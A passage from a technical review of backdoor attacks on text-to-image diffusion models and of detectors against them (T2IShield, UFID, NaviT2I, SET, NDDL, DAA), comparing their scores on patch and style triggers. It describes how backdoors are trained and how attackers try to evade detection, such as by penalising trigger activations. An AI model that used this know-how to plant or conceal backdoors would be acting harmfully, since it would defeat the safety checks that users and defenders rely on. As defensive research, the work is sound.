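Studies disagree about which cross-attention layers respond most to style. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers: 6 as the U-Net moves to coarser grids, 1 in the middle and 9 as it returns to finer ones. *StyleProtect* (2025) found that the middle layers responded more strongly to style words than to content words. *InstantStyle* (2024) reviews work with different results. One study found style in the blocks that return to finer grids, another built a system that sends content to the coarse layers and style to the fine ones, and a third separated style from content by training just two blocks.

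Some of this disagreement probably comes from the studies' methods. A layer can respond strongly to the word "watercolour" without making the picture look like a watercolour, so experiments that change a layer's input are better evidence of what it does than measurements of its response. The studies also use "style" to mean different things, from one painter's manner to the general look of a reference picture.

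*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) examined how a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, draws lettering inside pictures, such as the words on a shop sign. One layer controlled which words appeared, but no single layer controlled the style of the letters, which at least seven layers influenced. Lettering is a much narrower matter than the look of a whole picture, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few layers control style in every transformer.

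### When the model sets the style

Timing matters as well as location. According to research that *Realiz3D* (2026) summarises, the early denoising steps, when the latent is mostly noise, establish the picture's broad structure, and the late steps add fine detail. The paper also describes a progression from coarse to fine in the features that both U-Nets and diffusion transformers compute.

Style forms during more than one stage of generation. *SPAST* (2025) divides the process into three stages by noise level. High noise mainly affects content structure, medium noise affects both structure and style, and low noise mainly affects style patterns.

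*DreamWalk* (2024) varies when a style begins to guide the picture. A van Gogh style applied from the start typically changes the coarse layout, while one introduced late leaves the layout mostly alone and adds subtle effects such as the smooth texture of oil paint.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for restyling existing pictures, starts from an intermediate noise level of 0.7 for similar reasons. Starting with more noise risks changing the objects in the picture, while starting very late, when little noise is left, gives little room for a new style. This is compatible with the finding that low noise mainly affects style patterns, because the late steps can still change a picture's texture even though they can't easily give it a completely different look.

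Different parts of a style may also form at different denoising steps. *TASR* (2024) describes an earlier method, MATTE, that separates colour, object, layout and style by both denoising step and layer. *OMG* (2024), which studied how to combine several characters in one picture, found that the early steps govern layout, that lighting may be tied to layout, and that the characters' identities emerge later.

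The three BadT2I styles might therefore take effect at different stages of image generation. Removing colour is a broad change that could begin early, whereas the brushstrokes of an oil painting are fine detail that might come later. A patch's position and size are part of the layout, but the landscape inside it also contains fine detail. Patch and style triggers therefore probably don't act at opposite ends of the process.

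Measurements on backdoored models don't yet test this. Zhai and colleagues show half-finished pictures in which the trigger's effect builds up gradually for all three kinds of target. Li and colleagues split 50 steps into three stages and found that steps 16 to 30 were best for telling triggered prompts from clean ones, followed by the late steps and then the early ones. They suggest that the trigger has little visible effect in the early steps, and that normal prompts vary enough in the late steps to partly hide the backdoor.

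Other signals are clearest at other times. Lin and colleagues compared neuron activations with and without the trigger and found that the differences became clearer as generation went on, though they did not plot this for a patch or a style. One family of detectors instead uses activation differences in the first steps. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) found that at certain steps a backdoor makes the predicted noise change sharply from one step to the next. Each result shows when one signal is easiest to see, which may not be when the trigger most affects the picture.

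### Three meanings of "diffuse"

*Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) found style backdoors harder to remove than pixel backdoors and attributed this to the style being "more diffusely embedded across the image", but did not measure how diffuse it was. A backdoor could also be diffuse across the model's layers or its weights, and it can be diffuse in one of these senses without being diffuse in the others.

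A style backdoor is designed to change the whole image, but that does not show that the trigger's attention is spread equally widely across it. The direct evidence on attention is still the figure by Zhai and colleagues.

The repair experiments by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues offer some indirect support. They retrained the model so that the trigger's attention either scattered randomly over the picture or went blank. Scattering worked slightly better against the patch trigger, and blanking worked better against the style trigger. This would be expected if the style trigger's attention was already spread out, because scattering it further would change little. However, the results could also differ for other reasons, such as how easily the model learns each treatment.

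Claims about which layers produce a style backdoor's effect are mostly inferences from clean models, and their strength depends on the attack. Struppek and colleagues' attack leaves the denoiser unchanged, so research on which layers set style in clean models applies directly, at least as far as the trigger's text vectors match those of the style words.

The inference is weaker for BadT2I. Its style loss compares only the final noise predictions of the two denoisers, so the retrained one could reach the same prediction through a different internal computation. For a patch, there is no normal prompt whose computation the trigger could follow.

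In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined individual layers in backdoored models, including BadT2I. They multiplied the attention scores by a constant before the softmax and measured how much each layer's output changed. Triggered prompts generally produced larger and less regular changes than clean ones, across multiple layers and steps. This suggests that a backdoor's effects reach well beyond one layer. But a later layer may be passing on a change that began in an earlier one, and the study doesn't compare patches with styles.

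No study described here shows that a style backdoor changes more of the model's weights than a patch backdoor does. BadT2I retrains the whole U-Net in both cases, so the same number of weights can change. Styles take longer to train, but this isn't evidence that more weights change, since 8,000 steps could make large changes to a few weights or small changes to many.

Other attacks show that a backdoor doesn't need most of the weights. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) confined a backdoor with a fixed target image to 18 million of a model's 1,066 million parameters. For styles, the clearest evidence is the *Tuning Just Enough* attack, whose effect spread across the image although it changed less than 0.2% of the parameters.

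## Detectors that expect the trigger to control the whole image

Two early detectors for text-to-image models, T2IShield and UFID, catch most triggers that replace the whole picture but do much worse with patches and styles. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), trace the problem to trigger dominance, the assumption that a trigger fixes the whole output whatever else the prompt says. (The lead author also led the work on BadT2I.)

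The assumption comes from research on image classifiers. A classifier gives each picture a single label, so a trigger that controls the label controls the whole output. A defender can test a suspicious picture by altering the rest of it. If the label stays the same when it should have changed, the picture probably contains a trigger.

In some attacks on image generators, the trigger controls the whole image and the other words in the prompt hardly matter. VillanDiffusion, which retrains a small add-on to the denoiser, can make the word "mignneko" produce one particular picture. The target prompt attack by Struppek and colleagues replaces the user's description with a fixed one.

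Zhai and colleagues tested this inside four backdoored models by blanking out one word at a time in 500 prompts and recording how the share of strongly active neurons changed. With VillanDiffusion and the text-encoder attack, blanking out an ordinary word in a triggered prompt made little difference. Ordinary words still had a clear effect with BadT2I and with EvilEdit, an attack that edits the denoiser's attention weights to swap one object for another. The paper's BadT2I models all had pixel backdoors, so this experiment doesn't cover BadT2I's style version.

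### T2IShield: comparing attention maps

*T2IShield* looks for trigger dominance in the cross-attention maps. It is based on the idea that a trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its own content, which makes those words' maps more alike. It averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps and then applies one of two tests.

The norm test (in full, Frobenius norm threshold truncation) measures how far the maps are from their average:

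$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F.$$

$L$ is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$, and $\bar M$ is the average map. The Frobenius norm squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. A low $F$ means the maps are similar, so the test flags any prompt that scores below 2.5.

Suppose a prompt has two words and the picture has two positions. "Dog" has 0.9 of its weight on the left and 0.1 on the right, and "umbrella" has the reverse. The average of the two maps is 0.5 at each position. Each map differs from that average by 0.4 at both positions, so $F$ is about 0.57. If a trigger made both maps 0.5 at each position, $F$ would be 0.

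The covariance test (covariance discriminative analysis) uses more detail. It compresses each map to a list of 20 numbers and computes how every pair of those numbers varies together from token to token:

$$C_{jk}=\frac{\sum_{i}(a_{ij}-\mu_j)(a_{ik}-\mu_k)}{L-1}.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the list for token $i$, and $\mu_j$ is the average of the $j$-th numbers over all the tokens. The results form a 20 by 20 matrix. The test takes the logarithm of this matrix, which makes straight-line distances between matrices meaningful, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The classifier needs labelled examples of clean and triggered prompts to learn the difference. *T2IShield* used 3,000 of each and took the triggered ones from VillanDiffusion and the text-encoder attack.

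The paper tested both methods on new triggers and targets, but only with the same two attacks. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the test flags. The norm test scored 95.0 on the text-encoder attack and 78.0 on VillanDiffusion, where about a third of the prompts it flagged were clean. The covariance test scored 90.8 and 86.9, respectively.

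The covariance test depends on which attacks its classifier was trained on. Training only on VillanDiffusion lowered its score on the text-encoder attack from 90.8 to 79.7, and training only on the text-encoder attack lowered its score on VillanDiffusion from 86.9 to 79.0. The scores fell even though both attacks take over the whole picture, so there is little reason to expect the classifier to recognise a patch or style it wasn't trained on.

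### UFID: comparing several pictures

T2IShield needs access to the model's attention maps. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, designed a detector that needs only the prompt and the generated pictures, so it also works with a model behind an online service. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. It makes several versions of the prompt by adding unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
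2. It generates a picture from each version.
3. It turns each picture into a vector with an image encoder, usually CLIP, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. It combines the similarities into one score and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold set with 20 clean prompts.

The score, which the paper calls graph density, is

$$DS=\frac{\sum_{m<n}S_c(f(y_m),f(y_n))}{N(N-1)},$$

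where $y_m$ and $y_n$ are two of the $N$ pictures, $f$ is the encoder and $S_c$ is the cosine similarity. Four pictures make six pairs. If a trigger produces nearly the same picture each time and every pair has a similarity of 0.95, the score is 5.7/12, or 0.475. If the added phrases change the pictures enough to lower the similarities to 0.60, the score is 0.30.

Guan and colleagues support UFID with a theorem about noise triggers. The theorem assumes that clean pictures vary more than triggered ones, which is in doubt for patches and styles. They acknowledge that UFID will work poorly when triggered pictures vary as much as clean ones, and give BadT2I as an example.

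They also considered an attacker who tries to evade UFID by mixing clean pictures into the target set. In their test, which used a noise trigger meant to produce one fixed picture, this made detection harder but soon ruined the backdoor. An attacker who wants a patch or a style doesn't face this trade-off, because the pictures are meant to vary.

### Why patches and styles escape

If a prompt consists of BadT2I's trigger followed by "a dog in a park" and UFID adds "Iron Man", the model should try to draw Iron Man as well, whether or not it has a backdoor. A pixel backdoor keeps only the corner patch the same across pictures, so the other fifteen sixteenths of each picture can change. A black and white style backdoor removes the colour from every picture, but their subjects and layouts can still differ. The similarity UFID measures between these pictures depends on how strongly its encoder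 responds to colour compared with content.

T2IShield has a similar problem. A patch trigger that draws attention only in the corner barely affects the map for a dog in the middle. A style trigger could take attention weight everywhere without making the other words' maps alike. In the two-word example, if the trigger takes a fifth of the weight at both positions, the weights for "dog" fall from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.08, but the left position still has nine times the weight of the right.

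In this example, $F$ falls from 0.57 to about 0.37, but a harmless third word with the same flat map would lower it by the same amount. An open request for a black and white photo might therefore look as suspicious as a hidden one.

### Scores on whole images, styles and patches

Zhai and colleagues tested both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For most attacks, they took 1,000 captions and put the trigger in half of them. The table lists AUROC scores for six of their eight attacks.

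| Target | Attack | Part altered | Norm test | Covariance test | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed picture | VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Denoiser | 85.0 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| One fixed description | Target prompt attack | Text encoder | 95.4 | 94.1 | 72.9 |
| Style | Target attribute attack | Text encoder | 50.3 | 80.2 | 69.1 |
| Patch | BadT2I, invisible character | Denoiser | 51.2 | 62.1 | 47.6 |
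| Patch | BadT2I, "I like this photo." | Denoiser | 48.7 | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| Object | EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | Denoiser | 51.2 | 57.8 | 42.7 |

The norm test does no better than guessing on the style or on either patch. The covariance test and UFID both score higher on the style than on the patches. Compared with the patch that has the one-character trigger, the covariance test scores 18 points higher on the style and UFID scores 21.5 points higher. In this experiment, the patch is at least as hard to detect as the style, contrary to the common claim that style backdoors are harder to detect.

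The gap between the patch and the style depends partly on the trigger. When the patch was triggered by a sentence instead of an invisible character, the covariance test scored almost 9 points higher on it and UFID almost 15. Both detectors still scored higher on the style, but by only 9.5 points for the covariance test and 6.7 for UFID.

UFID also scored 27 points lower on the fixed description than on the fixed picture. The reason may be that even when the trigger overrides the rest of the prompt, a description such as "a whale leaps out of the water" allows many different pictures, because the starting noise affects the whale's position, the waves and the light.

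The results were similar when Zhai and colleagues switched to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and captions from Flickr. The covariance test again did better on the style (73.0) than on the one-character patch (62.8). The norm test scored 55.5 and 59.0, and UFID was slightly below 50 on both.

Even the better scores translated poorly into correct yes-or-no decisions. In the MS-COCO experiment, where guessing would be right half the time, the covariance test classified 66.1% of prompts correctly for the style and 53.4% for the one-character patch. UFID's accuracy was 55.5% and 47.1%. UFID also took about 33 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3090 graphics processor, compared with about 7.5 for either T2IShield test, because it had to generate four pictures.

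Neither detector transfers well to newer generators. Zhai and colleagues could not run T2IShield on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has no U-Net attention maps. UFID scored 48.3 on that model even when the trigger replaced the whole description, and 54.5 when it changed the style. Zhai and colleagues also found that small changes to the prompt strongly affect this model's pictures, which undermines a detector that relies on triggered pictures staying the same when the prompt changes.

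### Separating the target from the attacked component

The comparison between style and patch is seriously confounded because the style attack altered the text encoder, while the patch attack altered the denoiser. The style attack might have been easier to catch because changes to the text encoder leave clearer traces, rather than because it involved a style.

The covariance test's original training examples included the text-encoder attack but not BadT2I. If Zhai and colleagues used a classifier trained this way, its training had already covered the kind of tampering behind the style backdoor, which may partly explain its score of 80.2.

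Other rows of the table help to separate the two factors. VillanDiffusion also alters the denoiser, yet the covariance test scored 98.0 on it and UFID 99.9, so altering the denoiser is not enough to hide a backdoor from these detectors. The two text-encoder attacks differ mainly in their targets. When the target was a style rather than a fixed description, the norm test scored 45 points lower, the covariance test 14 lower and UFID 4 lower. The target clearly matters, but these rows don't show whether a patch or a style is harder to catch when the attacker alters the same component.

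Guan and colleagues come closest to answering that question. In an appendix to *UFID*, they tested all three of BadT2I's own backdoors, which all alter the denoiser. They did not use the ordinary version of UFID, which they had found could hardly separate clean from triggered prompts for the object backdoor. They added a second score that measures how badly a picture matches its prompt:

$$\text{Corre}(x,y)=-\langle \text{CLIP}(y),\text{CLIP}(x)\rangle.$$

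The angle brackets stand for the similarity between the vectors of picture $y$ and prompt $x$. If the prompt asks for a motorbike and the model draws a bicycle, the similarity is low and the score rises. An unrequested patch or a missing colour can lower the similarity too, though perhaps by less. The final score is the sum of this mismatch and a rescaled graph density.

The improved detector's AUROC was 90 on the pixel backdoor, 94 on the object backdoor and 86 on the style backdoor. When the attacked component was the same, the style backdoor was slightly harder to detect than the pixel backdoor, the opposite of what Zhai and colleagues found.

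But Guan and colleagues used only 100 prompts for each backdoor, all written by ChatGPT. By a standard approximation, a 4-point difference between two tests of that size has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The mismatch score also doesn't depend on trigger dominance, and the paper gives no separate results for that score. The experiment therefore can't show how ordinary UFID would rank BadT2I's patch and style.

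Ordinary UFID detected a text-encoder style backdoor better in Guan and colleagues' main experiments (AUROC 87) than in Zhai and colleagues' test (69.1). Guan and colleagues used black and white photographs as the style, while Zhai and colleagues used Rembrandt paintings. Removing the colour may make the pictures' CLIP embeddings more similar than a Rembrandt style does, so results for one style can't be assumed to hold for all styles. Guan and colleagues also took their captions from narrower collections, one of celebrity faces and one of Pokémon.

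### Why later papers report different scores

Later papers that tested the same detectors on BadT2I got very different results. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, by Li and colleagues, compares T2IShield and UFID with its own detector, SET. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, by a different group also led by someone named Li, compares them with its detector, NDDL.

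| Source | Model and prompts | BadT2I backdoor | T2IShield | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 1.4, MS-COCO | Patch, one-character trigger | 51.2 (norm), 62.1 (covariance) | 47.6 |
| Li and colleagues (SET) | 1.4, MS-COCO | Target not specified | 72.3 (norm), 99.8 (covariance) | 28.7 |
| Li and colleagues (NDDL) | 1.5, DiffusionDB | Target not specified | 84.6 (test not specified) | 71.4 |

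The covariance test is nearly useless in one row and nearly perfect in another, although both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MS-COCO captions. UFID's results range from 28.7 to 71.4.

UFID's score of 28.7 is too far below 50 to be the result of guessing, so the triggered pictures really were more varied than the clean ones. The SET study used 500 prompts of each kind, and with that many, chance would rarely move a score more than about 4 points from 50. Zhai and colleagues' 47.6 is within that range, so it is consistent with guessing.

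One possible cause is a backdoor that works only some of the time. BadT2I's black and white style originally had a success rate of 75.7%. If each of UFID's four pictures independently had that chance of losing its colour, all four would lose it only about a third of the time. Most of the remaining sets would mix colour and black and white pictures, so they might vary more than a set from a clean prompt. A patch with a success rate of 97.8% would appear in all four pictures about 91% of the time. Mixed sets might explain a low score if the SET study used a style backdoor, but the paper doesn't specify which version it tested.

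A defender could raise the score of 28.7 to 71.3 by reversing the rule and treating varied pictures as suspicious. But UFID scored 99.9 on VillanDiffusion in the same study, and the reversed rule would lower that to 0.1, so a defender would need to know which attack to expect before choosing a rule.

The two groups may not have tested the same BadT2I backdoor. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, for example, illustrates BadT2I with the prompt "motorbike parks under a tree". This suggests the object version, which turns motorbikes into bicycles. The paper also lists BadT2I among the attacks that T2IShield and UFID fail to detect, which agrees with Zhai and colleagues but not with the covariance score of 99.8.

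Another possible reason is how the covariance test was trained. A classifier trained on BadT2I examples could plausibly reach 99.8, but the SET paper doesn't say which examples it used. The same test scored only 5.5 on IBA, an attack that uses a sentence's grammatical structure as its trigger and was designed to avoid this kind of detection. The classifier evidently hadn't learned to recognise every attack in the study.

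However, training can't explain the norm test's rise from 51.2 to 72.3, because the test involves no training. The difference must come from the backdoored model, the choice of prompts or how the researchers ran the test. A different BadT2I target would be the simplest explanation, but the published details aren't enough to confirm or rule it out.

UFID's own settings can change its results. Guan and colleagues tested it with nine image encoders against the text-encoder attack on Pokémon captions, and the AUROC ranged from 66 to 94. The phrases added to the prompt and the prompt's length probably matter too. DiffusionDB, which the NDDL study used, contains prompts from real users. If those are longer than MS-COCO captions, one extra phrase may change the image less.

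The studies' results agree much better on VillanDiffusion. With MS-COCO captions, UFID scored 95.7 and 99.9 in Zhai and colleagues' two tests and 99.9 in the SET study, while the covariance test scored between 92.6 and 98.0. With Flickr captions, Zhai and colleagues' scores varied more, from 84.7 to 94.5 for UFID and 87.0 to 99.5 for the covariance test, but all were far above guessing. The differences between studies seem to matter less when a trigger always produces the same picture.

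## Detectors that measure the model's internal response

Patches and styles leave most of a picture free to vary, so detectors that look for repeated pictures or merged attention maps often miss them. But a trigger still has to change what happens inside the model to produce a patch or style. Several newer detectors measure that change and compare it with what ordinary words or clean prompts produce. They flag a large enough difference, whether the trigger alters one corner of the picture or all of it.

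### NaviT2I: masking one word at a time

When Zhai and colleagues tested T2IShield and UFID, they also introduced a detector of their own, NaviT2I. It relies on an effect they call early-step activation variation. Taking the trigger out of a prompt changes the denoiser's neuron activations more than taking out an ordinary word does, especially in the first steps. For each prompt, NaviT2I does the following:

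1. It runs the denoiser for one step on the full prompt and records the layers' outputs.
2. It replaces one token with a blank padding token and repeats the step from the same starting noise.
3. It measures how much the outputs changed and divides that by how much the text vectors changed.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other tokens, and flags the prompt if one token stands out.

NaviT2I skips very common words such as "a" and "on". An attacker could hardly use them as triggers, because the target would keep appearing in ordinary use.

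If $c$ is the full prompt and $c_k$ is the same prompt with token $k$ masked, the token's value is

$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert T(c)-T(c_k)\rVert_2}.$$

The numerator $\delta$ adds up the average change in each layer. The denominator is the distance between the two sets of text vectors from the text encoder $T$. Masking "dog" changes what the prompt means, so it should change the activations a lot. Dividing by the distance adjusts for this, so a high value means the activations changed more than the change in meaning would explain.

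The prompt's score compares the highest value with a typical one:

$$S(c)=\frac{\max(V)}{\text{mean}(V')}.$$

$V'$ leaves out every value at or above the 75th percentile, so that a trigger can't raise the average it has to beat.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a trigger followed by "a dog sits in a park under a red umbrella":

| Masked token | Change in activations | Change in text vectors | Value |
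|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 4 | 0.90 |
| dog | 2.4 | 8 | 0.30 |
| sits | 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 |
| park | 1.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| red | 1.0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| umbrella | 2.8 | 8 | 0.35 |

The 75th percentile is about 0.34, so $V'$ leaves out the trigger and "umbrella". The other four values average about 0.24, which gives a score of 3.8. If the trigger were removed and the other values stayed the same, the highest would be 0.35 and the score would be 1.6.

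NaviT2I can detect both patch and style triggers because $\delta$ averages over the grid. Suppose that masking a patch trigger changes a layer's output by 1.6 in the one-sixteenth of the grid under the patch and by nothing elsewhere. The average change is 0.1, the same as for a style trigger that changes the output by 0.1 everywhere. The method doesn't depend on where the change falls, but a patch trigger needs a much stronger local effect to score as high as a style trigger.

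Measuring only the first step saves a lot of time. Zhai and colleagues justify it with a theorem about how much the prompt matters at each noise level $\sigma_t$. For an ideally trained model, the difference between the predictions for two prompts has an upper bound proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

This factor is about 0.61 at a noise level of 1 and 0.000004 at a noise level of 0.2, so the prompt has almost no influence once the picture is nearly clean. The proof assumes a finite set of pictures, none of which makes any prompt certain or impossible.

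Zhai and colleagues also switched prompts partway through generation. The finished picture followed the earlier prompt, even when that prompt had guided fewer steps. They showed this with a patch backdoor and a whole-image backdoor. A style backdoor might behave differently, because a style introduced late can still change a picture's texture.

### NaviT2I's results on patches and styles

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I detected the text-encoder attack's Rembrandt style with an AUROC of 99.8 and BadT2I's patch with the invisible trigger with an AUROC of 97.0, both far above the scores of T2IShield and UFID. When Zhai and colleagues switched to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flickr captions, NaviT2I scored 99.6 on the style and 97.8 on the patch.

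The style was slightly easier to detect in both experiments, but here too the two attacks altered different components. The text encoder could even have made the style harder to detect, because a trigger that moves the backdoored encoder's text vectors a long way enlarges the denominator of $V_k$ and so lowers its value for the trigger. The score of 99.8 suggests that the activations changed enough to outweigh this.

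NaviT2I's performance can differ between backdoors with the same kind of target. Its scores on two object backdoors were 99.8 and 85.5, a larger gap than the one between its scores on the patch and style backdoors.

The best layers to measure also vary by attack. The patch score fell to 75.9 with only the U-Net layers that lead to coarser grids, but stayed close to 97 with only the middle layers or only those that return to finer grids. For one object backdoor, the layers leading to coarser grids worked better than the middle ones. Using all the layers saves the defender from guessing which ones the attack will affect. Zhai and colleagues didn't run this comparison on a style backdoor.

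NaviT2I's yes-or-no decisions were less accurate than one might expect from its AUROC scores. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it classified 91.8% of prompts correctly for the style and 91.4% for the patch. The cut-off was the average score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed it. In a test where half the prompts are clean, these false alarms alone lower accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. A defender can raise the cut-off to reduce them, but the detector will then miss more triggers.

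A cut-off chosen on one collection of prompts may not suit another. With Flickr captions and the old cut-off, accuracy on the style fell to 83.3%, though the AUROC was still 99.6. Flickr captions have about 10 words that NaviT2I can mask, compared with about 6 in MS-COCO captions. More words give more chances for a harmless one to stand out, which may explain some of the errors.

The shorter captions need about seven denoiser runs, one for the full prompt and one for each masked token. This took about 1.2 seconds per prompt, much less than T2IShield or UFID.

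Zhai and colleagues also tried to train a patch backdoor that would avoid detection, by penalising the trigger's effect on activations. With a light penalty, the backdoor worked but NaviT2I's AUROC stayed above 93. Heavier penalties made the patch appear at random or reduced the model's output to noise. They didn't try this with a style backdoor, where the trigger has to change the whole picture.

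### Writing style as a trigger

In another test, Zhai and colleagues used the style of the prompt as the trigger, so that no single word would reveal it. They rewrote captions in the style of the Bible with STRAP, a paraphrasing program, and used BadT2I's training method to make the model respond to that style.

The backdoor activated on only 28.5% of prompts containing the trigger and on 16.3% of ordinary ones. Zhai and colleagues didn't count this as a successful attack, so they didn't report a detection score for it.

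The result doesn't show whether a detector can find a backdoor whose target is a picture style. It also doesn't show that NaviT2I can detect a writing-style trigger, because the attack failed before the detection stage.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that a U-Net's simple cross-attention may not pick up the style of a text well, which would limit attacks that retrain the denoiser. The text encoder processes the whole sentence and may be better at learning a style trigger. IBA, the attack that uses grammatical structure as its trigger, alters the text encoder.

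### SET: strengthening and weakening attention

SET (April 2026), by Li and colleagues, measures how the model reacts when the defender interferes with its attention. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}\left(\lambda\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the layer works normally. A smaller $\lambda$ spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, while a larger $\lambda$ concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens.

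Take one position and two tokens, with values of 1 and 0. In this invented example, the first token's score is 1 point higher than the second's in a clean prompt, and 5 points higher in a triggered one:

| Prompt | Output at λ = 0.2 | Output at λ = 1 | Output at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Triggered | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Weakening the attention lowers the clean prompt's output by 0.18 and the triggered prompt's by 0.26. Strengthening it raises the clean output by 0.27 but the triggered output by 0.01. A single test might miss that the triggered output changes more than the clean one under weakening and less under strengthening.

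SET uses five scaling factors, from 0.2 to 20, during the first five denoising steps. It measures the mean squared change in the output of selected cross-attention layers that work on a 16 by 16 grid. Each prompt therefore gives one number for each combination of factor, step and layer. SET also scales the U-Net's self-attention, which relates image positions to one another, but it measures changes only in cross-attention.

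A small neural network then turns each list into a point, $z$. Li and colleagues trained it on 1,000 clean prompts to place their points close to a fixed centre $c$, by minimising

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\lVert z_i-c\rVert_2^2-R^2\right).$$

$R$ is the radius of the clean region, $N$ is the number of clean prompts, and $\nu$ controls how many of them may fall outside. The first term keeps the region small, and the second penalises clean prompts outside it. SET flags any new prompt whose point is outside the region. Since training uses only clean prompts, the defender doesn't have to know what a trigger or its target looks like.

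On BadT2I, SET and NaviT2I both reached an AUROC of 99.9, but SET's accuracy was 99.3% and NaviT2I's was 93.1%. Over five attacks, SET's average AUROC was 95.1 and NaviT2I's was 85.0.

The ablation, in which Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time, raises doubts about how dependable SET is. These are the AUROC scores for two of the settings:

| Setting | Scores |
|---|---|
| Number of clean training prompts | 600: 37.8; 800: 61.8; 1,000: 95.1; 1,200: 44.5; 1,500: 70.1 |
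| Denoising steps | 1: 14.3; 3: 42.0; 5: 95.1; 7: 68.3; 9: 30.8 |

Adding 200 clean prompts to the best setting made the detector worse than guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that too few prompts describe normal behaviour poorly, while too many make the clean region too large. But AUROC doesn't depend on where the region's edge is, so a larger region alone can't explain the drop. The network must also have arranged the points differently.

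This matters because a defender has no triggered prompts to find the best setting with. The high scores show that SET can separate clean from triggered prompts when its settings suit the attacks, but someone using it on an unfamiliar model couldn't be confident of the same result.

The theory behind SET doesn't remove this doubt. Li and colleagues prove that clean and triggered prompts react differently to scaling factors very close to 1, provided that the two kinds of prompt differ in their average sensitivity to scaling. Only experiments can show whether a given backdoor meets that condition. The theorem also doesn't establish which kind of prompt reacts more. SET uses factors far from 1, where Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not be accurate.

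### NDDL: learning how clean generations develop

NDDL (September 2026) comes from the other group, Li and colleagues, who study normal diffusion dynamics. It lets the model generate a picture as usual and checks whether each step follows from the last as it does for clean prompts.

At each step, NDDL summarises three parts of the process:

- **Attention.** It measures how widely each position spreads its attention over the words, how complex the attention pattern is, how much attention each word receives, and how much the attention heads differ.
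- **Latent.** It measures the size of the values, how fast they are changing, how sharply that change bends, and how much coarse and fine detail they contain.
- **Predicted noise.** It measures the size of the values, their spread, how fast they are changing, and their coarse and fine detail.

These measurements form a list $r_t$. A small network receives the list and the step number, and predicts the next list, $\hat r_{t+1}$. Li and colleagues trained this network only on clean prompts. The detector then calculates its error on a new prompt:

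$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of measurements. NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score.

Averaging the error within windows keeps the other steps from diluting a brief disturbance. If the error is 1.0 for five consecutive steps and 0.1 for the other 45, it averages only 0.19 over all 50 steps but 1.0 over the window containing just those five.

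None of the measurements records where in the picture a change occurs. A patch might show up as extra fine detail in the latent, and a loss of colour as a change in the size of the latent's values. NDDL can detect either without being told which to look for, because it flags any departure from the predicted course. It could therefore also flag a clean prompt that is unlike the ones in its training set.

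NDDL's AUROC on BadT2I was 99.2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.0 on the larger SDXL. To see where this came from, Li and colleagues tested the signals separately on version 1.5:

| Signals used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention | 62.3 |
| Latent | 59.5 |
| Predicted noise | 62.9 |
| Latent and predicted noise | 70.9 |
| Attention and predicted noise | 86.9 |
| Attention and latent | 88.8 |
| All three | 99.2 |

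The three signals together are almost perfect, although each alone is only a little better than guessing. Simply adding up weak evidence wouldn't achieve this, because if the signals were independent and their scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the best combination would reach only about 70.

The extra accuracy probably comes from how the signals relate to one another. A change in the latent and a change in the attention may each be normal for some prompts but rarely occur together in a clean generation. Only a network that receives both signals can learn this. The ablation covers only BadT2I, so detecting other attacks may depend on a different combination of signals.

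Li and colleagues' detector also worked better when it learned the normal course of generation than when it used the raw differences between neighbouring steps. *Backdoor Sentinel* relies on a simpler comparison of this kind, between the noise predictions at neighbouring steps.

NDDL can take its measurements during generation, so it needs no extra denoiser runs. But it works best on the middle steps, so a defender has to let generation run past the halfway point before getting an answer. NaviT2I uses only the first step, and SET uses the first five.

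### DAA and STEDF

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses the finding that attention to the end-of-text token fades more slowly when a prompt contains a trigger. Its detector, DAA, has two versions. The simpler one, DAA-I, measures how much each token's attention map changes from one step to the next:

$$\Delta I_i^t=\lVert M_i^{t+1}-M_i^t\rVert_F.$$

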